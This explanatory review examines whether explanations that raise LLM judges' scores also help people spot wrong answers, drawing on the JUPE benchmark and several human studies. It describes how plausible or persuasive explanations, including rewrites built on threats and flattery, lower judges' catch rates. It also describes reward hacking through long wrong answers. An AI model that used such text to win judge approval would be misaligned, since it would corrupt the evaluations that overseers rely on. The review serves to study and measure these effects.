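# Do explanations that persuade automated judges also help people catch model errors?

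## Automated judges, human users and how error detection is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score, compare or accept text that another language model wrote. Developers use these judges because human graders are slow and expensive. The judges' scores now decide which answers a model learns to give during training, which of several drafts a user sees, and sometimes which version of a model a company releases. Much of the text they review consists of an answer and an explanation of why it is right. The model's users also read these explanations and need them to help reveal when an answer is wrong. It is an open question whether explanations that judges score highly also help people notice these errors. The same question arises for the citations and confidence statements that models attach to their answers.

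### What a judge does and what a user does

The judge's prompt contains a question, one or more answers and grading instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers. In reference-guided scoring, it grades the answer against a reference answer, which is useful for factual questions that the judge model might get wrong on its own.

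Reinforcement learning uses these verdicts to train models. In the set-up that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge reads a question, an answer and one criterion from a rubric, and outputs True or False. The answer gets a fixed reward for that criterion if the output is True, and nothing otherwise. The training algorithm then makes answers with higher rewards more likely. One such algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to the same question and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the group provides no learning signal, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) counts such groups as one measure of how useful a judge is. The same paper trained models with a smaller judge and then graded them with a larger one, so the check on the smaller judge also came from a model.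 Selection is simpler and needs no training. A system writes, for instance, sixteen answers and sends out the one the judge scores highest.

A user, by contrast, sees one answer, perhaps with an explanation, and must decide whether to act on it, usually without a reference to check it against. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates, showed them problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam together with a model's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They wanted participants who knew enough to follow an explanation but too little to check the answer themselves.

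A style of explanation can leave a judge's ranking of answers unchanged and still mislead a user who relies on one of them. Suppose the style adds one point to every score a judge gives, for right and wrong answers alike. If all the candidates use it, their ranking stays the same, and neither selection nor GRPO is affected. But a user who becomes slightly more willing to accept every answer will act on more wrong ones. If only some candidates use the style, they win more often than they should, and training makes the style more common.

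"Explanation" here means text offered in support of an answer. It may be a reasoning trace (the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers), a summary of that trace, or a justification that a model writes afterwards. Judges often write text to justify their verdicts too, which is called a judge rationale. For example, an explanation might argue that a chart shows Ethiopia in second-to-last place, while a rationale might argue that the answer deserves 8 out of 10 because it reads the chart carefully. Accurate verdicts don't show that a judge's rationales are sound. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant method for training pairwise judges, in which the judge writes its reasoning and then a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches a preference label and 0 if it doesn't. Every word of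 the reasoning gets the same credit, so a judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason receives the same reward as one that reaches it for a good reason.

### Counting caught errors

An evaluator, human or model, accepts or rejects each answer in a set that contains both right and wrong answers. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, or one minus the catch rate. When a person accepts a wrong answer from a model, researchers call this overreliance. The hit rate is the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts.

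A high catch rate proves little by itself, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory deals with this problem. Psychologists first applied it to perception, in tasks such as hearing a faint tone, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. The theory supposes that each answer leaves the evaluator with some impression of correctness. The impression is stronger on average for right answers, but it varies from one answer to the next, and the evaluator accepts whenever it passes a threshold. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the average impression that right answers make and the average impression that wrong answers make. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point halfway between those averages. With acceptance of a right answer as the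 hit,

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means that the evaluator cannot tell right from wrong. A negative c means a general tendency to accept, and a positive c means a general tendency to reject. Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate d' and c from rejection rates, which gives the same numbers.

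An invented example shows what the two measures add. A reader sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, under four conditions.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Catch rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Persuasive explanation | 85 | 49 | 68% | 51% | 1.06 | −0.51 |
| Warning that the model errs | 51 | 15 | 68% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.51 |
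| Informative explanation | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

The persuasive explanation lowers the reader's accuracy by two points and catch rate by nineteen. Accuracy falls so little because the reader accepts more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and d', which measures how well the reader tells them apart, doesn't change. The warning makes the reader reject more answers of both kinds. It raises the catch rate more than the informative explanation does, but it gives the reader no information about any particular answer, and only the informative explanation raises d'.

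Accuracy generally hides this kind of loss. Cai and colleagues point out that an evaluator who accepts every answer scores 50% on a balanced set, the same as one who flips a coin. The distortion gets worse as models improve. If 90% of the answers were right, the persuasive explanation would raise the invented reader's accuracy from 70% to about 82%, while the catch rate would still fall from 70% to 51%.

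Because accuracy does rise, a lower c is not always a fault. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the same two measures to people who take advice from AI systems. In their model, accepting advice more readily improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person. An explanation that encourages people to trust a strong model may therefore serve someone who only wants the best average result, but it does not serve someone whose job is to catch the remaining errors.

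Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d' is independent of the threshold only if the impressions follow normal curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, and that this cannot be tested with accept-or-reject data. A small change in d' is therefore somewhat suspect when c changes a lot. Short experiments often produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, which have no finite z value. If a reader accepts all four wrong answers in a session, for example, the false acceptance rate is 1, and the usual correction replaces it with 3.5/4, or 0.875.

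Prior knowledge also contributes to d', since a reader may accept a right answer because she already knew it, not because of the explanation. Comparing responses to the same questions with and without the explanation separates its effect from that of prior knowledge. Many studies of AI advice instead ask people to decide first and then let them revise. Berger and colleagues assume that advice makes a difference only where the person at first disagreed with the AI, so a d' from their analysis is not directly comparable to a d' over all answers.

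Pairwise judging involves no threshold, so the share of correct choices measures discrimination directly, provided that the evaluator does not already favor either option. A d' of 1.05 should correspond to about 77% correct choices. If only one of the two answers comes with a persuasive explanation, the readiness to accept that would lower c when answers are judged one at a time can become a bias toward the explained answer.

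### Rating an explanation and using it

A person can rate how clear, complete or convincing an explanation is without deciding whether the answer is true, but a person who uses the explanation has to accept or reject the answer, and can be wrong. LLM judges can do either task, depending on the prompt. A judge that scores clarity from 1 to 10 is rating the explanation. The judges that Cai and colleagues tested saw a picture, a question and an answer, with no reference answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct, which is much closer to what a user does. Catch rates and false acceptance rates can be calculated only from decisions to accept or reject answers, though a researcher who has numerical scores for correctness can convert them into such decisions at each possible cut-off.

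Preference labels are the clearest case of a rating that reveals little about errors. When a label must name one of two responses as better, every pair has a winner, even when both answers are wrong. Agreement can also mislead, although it is at least a response to the answer. In the invented example, the persuasive explanation raises overall acceptance from 50% to 67% while the informative one leaves it at 50%, so ranking the explanations by agreement would favor the wrong one.

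In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust (an attitude), reliance (a behavior) and appropriate reliance (following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice). They reviewed 22 studies, chosen because each had an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Eight of the studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their minds after its advice, but neither figure accounts for whether the advice was correct. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) similarly separates how satisfying users find an explanation from whether they spot the erroneous predictions.

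Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had 800 participants each read one model's verdict on a moral scenario, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted error. Participants said whether they saw an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system. Agreement and trust were positively correlated (0.82), and both were negatively correlated with error detection (−0.29 and −0.45). Some negative correlation is reasonable, because a reader who spots an error has good reason to trust the system less. Average trust was 3.23 on a seven-point scale for sound reasoning and 2.22 for reasoning with an invented detail.

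Their result on tone is harder to explain away. Compared with neutral phrasing, confident phrasing such as "it is evident that" cut the odds that a reader reported an error by about two fifths. Agreement and trust stayed roughly unchanged, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect. The estimate combines sound and flawed reasoning, so readers may have become less willing to report errors in general rather than worse at spotting real ones.

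Palod and colleagues found a similar mismatch between how helpful people rated explanations and how well they caught errors. After each problem, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. One-sided justifications, which a model wrote afterwards to defend the answer, got the highest ratings, with 83% of responses favorable. Their readers also accepted 58% of the wrong answers, the highest share in any condition. A version that argued both for and against the answer got 72% favorable ratings, and its readers accepted 47% of the wrong answers. With 25 people per condition and four wrong answers each, the eleven-point gap in acceptance could be chance. A larger study would be needed to show that helpfulness ratings actively mislead, but these results give no sign that the ratings were higher for the explanations that best protected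 readers.

### What a judge's approval could mean for people

An explanation that raises an LLM judge's scores may do so by making errors easier to see, for both the judge and people. For example, a solution that shows its work lets both check each step for the mistake. When errors become easier to see, d' rises for both, while c may rise, fall or stay the same. Right answers score higher and wrong ones lower, so the average score rises only if the gains outweigh the losses. A model trained on these scores can best improve them by being right.

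The explanation may instead persuade both the judge and people whether or not the answer is right. Then c falls and d' stays roughly the same for both, so both catch rates fall. The judge's approval would still predict human approval very well, but it would suggest that people were catching fewer errors.

The text may also exploit a weakness that only the judge has. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a possible example, in which less capable judge models may accept very long wrong answers as correct. This leads to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. If people don't share the weakness, their d' and c do not change, but they may share it, since long answers tire people too. If the text raises the judge's ratings of right and wrong answers equally, the judge's c falls and its d' stays the same, but if it mainly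 raises the ratings of wrong answers, both fall. For example, if the evaluator in the table still accepted 70 right answers but accepted 50 wrong ones instead of 30, d' would drop from 1.05 to 0.52 and c from 0 to −0.26.

Real explanations probably mix these effects, and may persuade people as well as judges, though to a lesser degree. We can tell from a judge's results whether an explanation improved the judge's own discrimination, but not whether it persuades everyone or only judges, because the judge's c can fall in the same way in both cases. Across 14 judges, Cai and colleagues found a lower c on average and no clear change in d', which counts against the idea that the explanations helped those judges see errors. To find out how the same explanations affect people, researchers would need to have people accept or reject the same answers with and without the explanations.

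## Plausible explanations and wrong answers: a test of 14 judges

JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), an October 2026 benchmark for LLM judges by Cai and colleagues, keeps an image, a question and a proposed answer fixed and changes only the explanation that comes with the answer. If the share of wrong answers that a judge catches then changes, the explanation is almost certainly the cause.

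### The items and the explanations

The questions come from six existing datasets of medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered the questions first, with extended thinking on, and the researchers dropped any that it got wrong or flagged as ambiguous or mislabeled. They drew 180 main items from the rest. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, then got 84 of these right and 96 wrong, so the errors in the main set come from a model's attempts to answer correctly.

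Another 70 items use easy questions, which at most one screening model had missed. For these, the researchers told GPT-5.4 mini to invent a plausible wrong answer and argue for it.

GPT-5.4 mini also wrote three kinds of plausible explanation, each 80 to 100 words long:

- A plain explanation is a justification written after the fact, by a model that sees the image, the question and the answer.
- A chain-of-thought explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote as it produced the answer.
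- A persuasive explanation rewrites that reasoning with one of 41 techniques, such as threats, compliments or expert endorsement.

Two controls go with them. The generic control is a stock paragraph about "key visual elements" that would suit any picture. The mismatched control uses the reasoning from another item in the same domain, so a question about GDP might come with an account of Tajikistan's disease burden.

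The judge chooses between "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" and "definitely correct". The first two count as rejections.

### What happened to the verdicts

These are averages over the 14 judges. The last two columns give the change from the condition without an explanation.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d' |
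|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

All three plausible explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% because the two effects nearly cancelled out. For one judge, Google's Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose even though the catch rate fell by 8 to 10 points.

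The averages are enough to redo the calculation for the plain condition. Without an explanation, the judges accepted 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, so d' = 0.73 − 0.19 = 0.54 and c = −(0.73 + 0.19)/2 = −0.46. With a plain explanation, they accepted 87.4% and 70.3%, so d' = 1.15 − 0.53 ≈ 0.61 and c = −0.84. The changes, about +0.07 and −0.38, are close to the published +0.04 and −0.39. They don't match exactly because Cai and colleagues calculated d' and c for each judge before averaging, and the z function is not linear.

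The shift in c is well established, but the evidence that d' did not change is weaker. The 95% interval for the change in d' under plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Since d' started at about 0.54, it could have fallen by nearly a third or risen by nearly half.

Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had themselves called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation when a plausible one was added, and they called 23% "definitely correct". Some of this could be noise, since the order of the options was random, but under the generic control they accepted only 10% and called 7% "definitely correct".

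A more lenient judge also makes the model it grades look more accurate. If a model's true accuracy is θ, and the judge accepts a share h of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is hθ + f(1 − θ). With JUPE's averages, a model that is right half the time scores 67% without explanations and 79% with plain ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct this bias using the judge's error rates. JUPE's results imply that those rates must be measured with the same kind of explanation. Correcting the 79% score with the no-explanation rates, for example, gives an accuracy of 111% instead of 50%.

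Persuasive explanations lowered the catch rate even on questions the judges could usually answer. On the 70 easy items, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly, the catch rate fell from 84% to 77% with persuasive explanations, the only kind tried on this set. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, yet its catch rate still fell 6 points. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a failure consistent with this: a judge reads an image correctly when asked about it directly, but doesn't apply what it saw when grading a plausible response. Being able to answer does seem to help, since the drop on the easy items is about half the size of the drop on the main set, where the judges averaged only 52% when asked directly. Because every proposed answer in the easy set is wrong, we can't tell whether c or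 d' changed.

### Which features of the text mattered

Generic text made the judges very slightly stricter, which rules out the simplest explanation, that judges go easier on any answer with a paragraph attached. Mismatched text made all 14 judges much stricter. It produced the highest catch rate in the study, but it also made the judges reject more than half of the right answers. As with the warning in the invented example earlier, the judges caught many more errors with almost no change in d'.

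The judges were therefore responding to whether the text contained an argument for this particular answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found a related effect with text-only questions. When they put four true but irrelevant statements, such as one giving the length of the Earth's orbit, in front of an otherwise unchanged reasoning trace, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%. So a judge can reject an answer because the text around it is odd, just as it can accept one because the text is fluent, and in neither case is it checking the answer.

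The amount of rhetoric in an explanation made no measurable difference to how much the judges' catch rate fell. Three language models rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for how much it tried to persuade the reader by means other than describing the evidence. They agreed closely on which techniques were the most rhetorical, but across the 41 techniques the ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with the drop in catch rate. Threats, rated highest, lowered the catch rate by 15.2 points, and the "information-dense" style, rated lowest, lowered it by 14.4.

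One likely reason is that every rewrite had to preserve the evidence in the original reasoning. The techniques changed how that evidence was presented, but the plain explanations show that it was already sufficient. There was also little consistent variation to predict, because the judges disagreed about which techniques worked best, and a judge's own ranking shifted depending on whether the writer of the explanation had seen the image. The rhetoric was fairly mild, with no technique averaging above 3 out of 5, so stronger manipulation might have a different effect. Still, a developer who screened explanations for pushy language would have removed very little of this effect.

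How explanations were presented mattered more. On a separate set of questions about everyday photographs, plain explanations lowered the catch rate of 12 judges from 73.0% to 57.5%. Drawing a red box around the object that the answer named lowered it to 50.3%. The box shows only where that object is, not whether the answer is right. In another test, the researchers merged the answer and explanation into one reply, as a chatbot would. Six open-source judges raised their ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when the two were in separate fields.

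### Two exceptions, and the question of stronger judges

When judges saw explanations, the catch rate of the eight open-source ones fell by about 20 points on average. Four of the six proprietary judges dropped by 4 to 13 points, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, caught more errors.

Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation, the most of any proprietary judge, and 67.7% with a plain one. Its c rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the explanation was plain, persuasive, chain-of-thought or generic, so adding text made it a little stricter and the content hardly mattered. Without an explanation, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 28.1% of wrong answers and could barely tell them from right ones. Plain explanations raised its d' by 0.50, the largest gain of any judge. Part of that gain may not come from the explanations' content, because generic text, which contains no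 information about the answer, raised Luna's d' by 0.29. Part may also be chance, since there were under a hundred answers of each kind. On the photographs, Luna's catch rate fell slightly, from 75.0% to 70.8%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also differed in its reasoning setting. The researchers set each judge's reasoning to the lowest level available, which was "low" for Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. These settings affect how far the results apply to judges that are allowed to reason at length. With extended thinking, GPT-5.4 had answered every question that made it into the benchmark. As a judge with its reasoning off, it caught 35% of the wrong answers even without added explanations. Asking six open-source judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the effect of explanations only a little, but nobody has run JUPE on a frontier model with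 full reasoning.

Tu and colleagues argue that strong judges use reasoning traces as evidence, while weak ones are simply persuaded by them. They tested this on factual questions that a small model, Qwen3-8B, had mostly got wrong. When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, showing it the reasoning cut the share of wrong answers it caught from 50% to 14%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share rose from 71% to 92%, and its verdicts matched the truth more often. But Claude also rejected more right answers, 44% instead of 9%, and its d', which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. Its verdicts matched the truth more often because it had become stricter and 77% of the answers were wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that each additional step a trace asserts gives an overseer one more thing to doubt, which would fit this result.

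So these figures suggest that the strong judge moved its threshold in the safer direction, but not that it was better at spotting errors. Even that shift may depend on which model wrote the reasoning. When the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, every judge accepted more wrong answers.

### Attempts to protect the judges

Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions to the prompt on ten of the judges. Without them, these judges caught 40.2% of wrong answers when given no explanation and 24.4% when given a persuasive one. Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised the second rate to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive, or asking them to summarize it first, changed the average by less than a percentage point.

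Two small Gemma models account for about three quarters of the average gain from the conservative instruction. The instruction did not clearly improve discrimination. d', calculated from the averages, is between 0.51 and 0.55 with no explanation, with an explanation, and with either of the two better prompts. Only the criterion c changes, from −0.50 without an explanation to −0.95 with one, and back to −0.79 with the conservative instruction. Judges caught more wrong answers when the explanation was hidden than with any prompt, but they also rejected 22.5% of right answers, compared with 11% to 14% with the prompts.

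The instruction to answer first was not tested well, because the same prompt told judges to output only a letter for their verdict. A judge with its reasoning off therefore had nowhere to work out the answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a study of training against judges, made a small judge write down its own answer before comparing, and its false acceptance rate fell from 72% to 1%. But that judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, while JUPE's judges could answer only about half of the main questions.

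Prompting had failed to help in an earlier study. In *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024) had one model recommend an answer to a multiple-choice question and counted how often a second model, the judge, picked it. Llama2, a leading open model at the time, followed the recommendation 87% of the time when it came with an explanation. When told to ignore all outside opinions, it still followed explained recommendations 90% of the time. Like other agreement rates, these combine good and bad advice, so they are weak evidence of whether the judge can tell the two apart.

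Unlike JUPE, the 2024 study found that Llama2 followed recommendations more often when they came without an explanation, doing so 94% of the time. On school arithmetic, it accepted 98% of wrong recommendations without an explanation and 16% of those with one. The wrong answers were random numbers, and the arguments for them often contained obvious mistakes. An explanation can evidently expose an error when the argument has to become incoherent to reach the answer. In JUPE, by contrast, a model could write a coherent paragraph for nearly any wrong answer.

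It is unknown whether the same explanations would mislead people. Four people checked the questions and reference answers for 60 of JUPE's items. They accepted 93% of the reference answers, so a few answers labeled wrong may have been right. They also rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for readability and coherence. Chain-of-thought and persuasive explanations averaged 4.5 for coherence and the two controls averaged 1.9, but these scores reflect how well the text read as reasoning for the answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The raters never judged the proposed answers, so JUPE does not measure how often people catch wrong answers.

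## Reasoning traces and justifications: what readers catch

Palod and colleagues (May 2026) ran an exam study in which people accept or reject the answers, a kind of experiment that JUPE leaves out. They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures don't really support that, and readers have to calculate for themselves how many errors people caught.

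### The same answers with five kinds of text

The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning traces are visible. Each participant judged eight of them, four right and four wrong. Four questions were the same for everybody and the other four came at random from the full set. Each correct judgment earned 25 cents on top of a base payment of three dollars. Participants saw one of the following:

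- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's complete trace, including its second thoughts and rechecks
- the answer with a short summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, similar to what commercial chatbots display
- the answer with a one-sided justification by another model, DeepSeek V3, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong
- the answer with V3's reasons why it might be correct and why it might be incorrect

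The main measure in the paper is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

A reader can lower false trust just by accepting more right answers, without catching any more errors. This doesn't change the false acceptance rate, which is the share of all wrong answers that the reader accepts. The catch rate, d' and c in the table below are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

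| Condition | Judged correct | False trust | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Catch rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 45.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 75.0% | 46.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
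| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper has another table of accuracy and recall (the share of right answers accepted), based on slightly different counts. Half the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of recall and the catch rate. The catch rate is therefore twice the accuracy minus recall, which is 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7% for the answer-only group. The same calculation gives 45% for the trace, 48% for the summary, 42% for the one-sided justification and 53% for the two-sided version. All of these are within about a point of the rates in the table above.

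### Did the explanations mislead people?

Palod and colleagues write that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in their results the answer-only group has the highest false trust of the five groups. In a footnote, they attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it would mean that the explanations helped.

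People accepted wrong answers about equally often with the trace (54.0%) and without it (54.2%), but they accepted 75% of right answers with it and 60% without. Only the one-sided justification lowered the catch rate, by about four points.

The trace matched the two-sided version on accuracy and had a marginally higher d', yet the paper also describes the two-sided version as the only one that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Both the two-sided version and the summary led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer-only group did, though the summary's margins were smaller.

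The two-sided version has the highest catch rate, which may be reason enough for someone who mainly wants to avoid errors to prefer it. But most of its advantage over the one-sided justification comes from a stricter threshold for accepting answers: c is −0.19 instead of −0.42, while d' is only 0.10 higher. The published example suggests why. Its case against a correct solution to an integral lists slips that somebody could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but identifies none in this solution. Text like that may work partly as a warning, but it can't be only a warning, since c is almost the same as with no explanation and d' is higher than with no explanation.

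None of these differences is secure. The paper's appendix reports regressions that allow for differences between people and between questions, and every comparison is with the two-sided version. Two of the twelve comparisons of people's judgments pass the usual 5% threshold:

- Readers of the one-sided justification had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70).
- The answer-only group had 28% lower odds of judging an answer correctly (odds ratio 0.53 to 0.97).

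A claim that the trace or the one-sided justification increases false trust requires comparing each with the answer alone, and no test does this. The two positive results are also fragile. The appendix also gives unadjusted differences, and for both results the interval includes zero. The regression intervals are narrower than would normally be expected from roughly 100 wrong answers per condition. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.56 for the one-sided justification, with an interval from 0.89 to 2.75.

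The apparent gain from the trace is no more certain. If every judgment counts as independent, the interval for its 0.41 advantage in d' over the answer alone runs from about −0.1 to +0.9. The difference in catch rate is close to zero, but its interval extends about 14 points in either direction, so a drop of around 13 points, like the one among JUPE's judges, is still just possible. This experiment is too small to show whether people resist what misleads LLM judges.

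Its more suggestive result, about how people used the trace, comes from splitting their verdicts by the helpfulness ratings described earlier. When readers said the trace had helped, they caught 8 of 51 wrong answers, and when they said it hadn't, they caught 38 of 49 (counts recovered from the published percentages). When they said it had helped, they also accepted 55 of 62 right answers. They were accepting most answers, right or wrong, so their d' was only about 0.2, compared with about 0.8 when they said it hadn't helped.

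People may have accepted an answer when its reasoning was easy to follow and rejected it when they got lost. But they rated the trace after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an answer may well be reluctant to call the argument for it helpful. Asking for the rating before the verdict would help to separate these possibilities.

### Finding the faulty step

Whether readers judge the final answer correctly is a coarse measure of how well they check the reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, a study from September 2026, Lim, Shin and Hong asked 50 students to find the step where the reasoning went wrong. They used arithmetic, factual and logic problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in six formats, and inserted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the traces. In this part of the study, each student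 saw one problem in all six formats, some sound and some flawed, and chose a faulty step, "no error" or "I cannot determine" for each.

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Faulty step found | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Several sampled chains with a vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
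| A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| A series of subproblems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
| A reusable template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 |

The students flagged 92% to 96% of flawed traces in every format, with d' between about 2.2 and 2.9. Format seems to have mattered much more for locating the error. Among readers who picked out a step, those given step-by-step reasoning nearly always chose the right one, while those given a plan and its execution did so only a little more than half the time.

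Lim and colleagues emphasize a mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them. The planned format supports this, since it got the most votes but did poorly on locating errors. However, it beat step-by-step reasoning by only two votes, and the students' answers to a more specific question matched their performance quite well. When asked which format made it easiest to identify where the reasoning went wrong, they most often named subproblems and then step-by-step reasoning, the two formats in which they had located the most errors. Lim and colleagues object that subproblems had the highest false-alarm rate, 20.8% against 7.7% for step-by-step reasoning, but these rates come from small counts (5 of 24 and 2 of 26).

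The study's design probably explains much of the very high detection rates. The students were looking for a faulty step, and they could compare six versions of one solution. An inserted error may also clash with the correct reasoning around it, whereas a model that misreads a question can reason consistently from the misreading. The formats also differed in length and wording, and all the traces came from one model.

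People were far worse at catching a model's own errors in an August 2026 experiment. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, redesigned the trace for readers to check. Each step gave its goal, premises and partial result, with enough context for a reader to check it separately. Clicking on a step highlighted the earlier steps it depended on. A reader who found a mistake could comment on that step, and the model, Llama 3.3-70B, would redo the solution from there.

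The 80 participants each checked four school-level arithmetic problems, two of which the model had got wrong. About half used the new interface, and the rest saw an ordinary step-by-step trace.

| Measure | Structured trace | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 62% | 68% |
| Participants who caught at least one error | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
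| Share of errors corrected, among those participants | 36% | 60% |

The gains in ease of use and usefulness are statistically significant, but the losses in accuracy and corrections are not. The difference in how many people caught any error falls just short of significance. Still, people did worse on every measure of performance with a design intended to help them check.

The published numbers also limit what the catch rates could be. If 13 people caught one or both of their errors, they caught at most 26 of the group's 74, or 35%. The group's accuracy of 62% means it caught at least 24%, even if it accepted every right answer. The same reasoning puts the catch rate for the ordinary trace between 36% and 56%. So readers of the structured trace missed roughly two thirds to three quarters of the errors, although most adults could do the arithmetic themselves, and they rated the system nearly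 six out of seven for usefulness.

Schröppel suggests length as a possible cause. The structured solutions were about three times as long as ordinary ones, because each step repeated context that an ordinary trace leaves implicit. The sample is also a limitation, because the study excluded about a third of the people it recruited for failing attention checks or repeatedly copying text from the problems and solutions. Those who remained may not be typical of people checking work that matters to them.

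### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Researchers had seen explanations raise acceptance without improving judgment well before reasoning traces existed. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were, on tasks from three datasets. People with the advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement but made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

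Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is closer to a choice than a bias. Others had treated it as a bias, in which people see an explanation and stop thinking. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of going along with the AI. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, the explanation gives them little reason to check.

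In a test with mazes, participants had to pick the real exit from four, with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed the AI's path, and the line went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but following a line and watching for walls is quick. The line reduced how often people accepted wrong exits on the largest mazes, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones.

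Other experiments in the series, which involved 731 people in total, directly varied the effort needed to check an explanation and the reward for a correct answer. A path written out in words ("left, up, right, up"), for example, is harder to check than a highlighted one. People accepted more wrong answers when the explanation was harder to check and fewer when a correct answer paid more.

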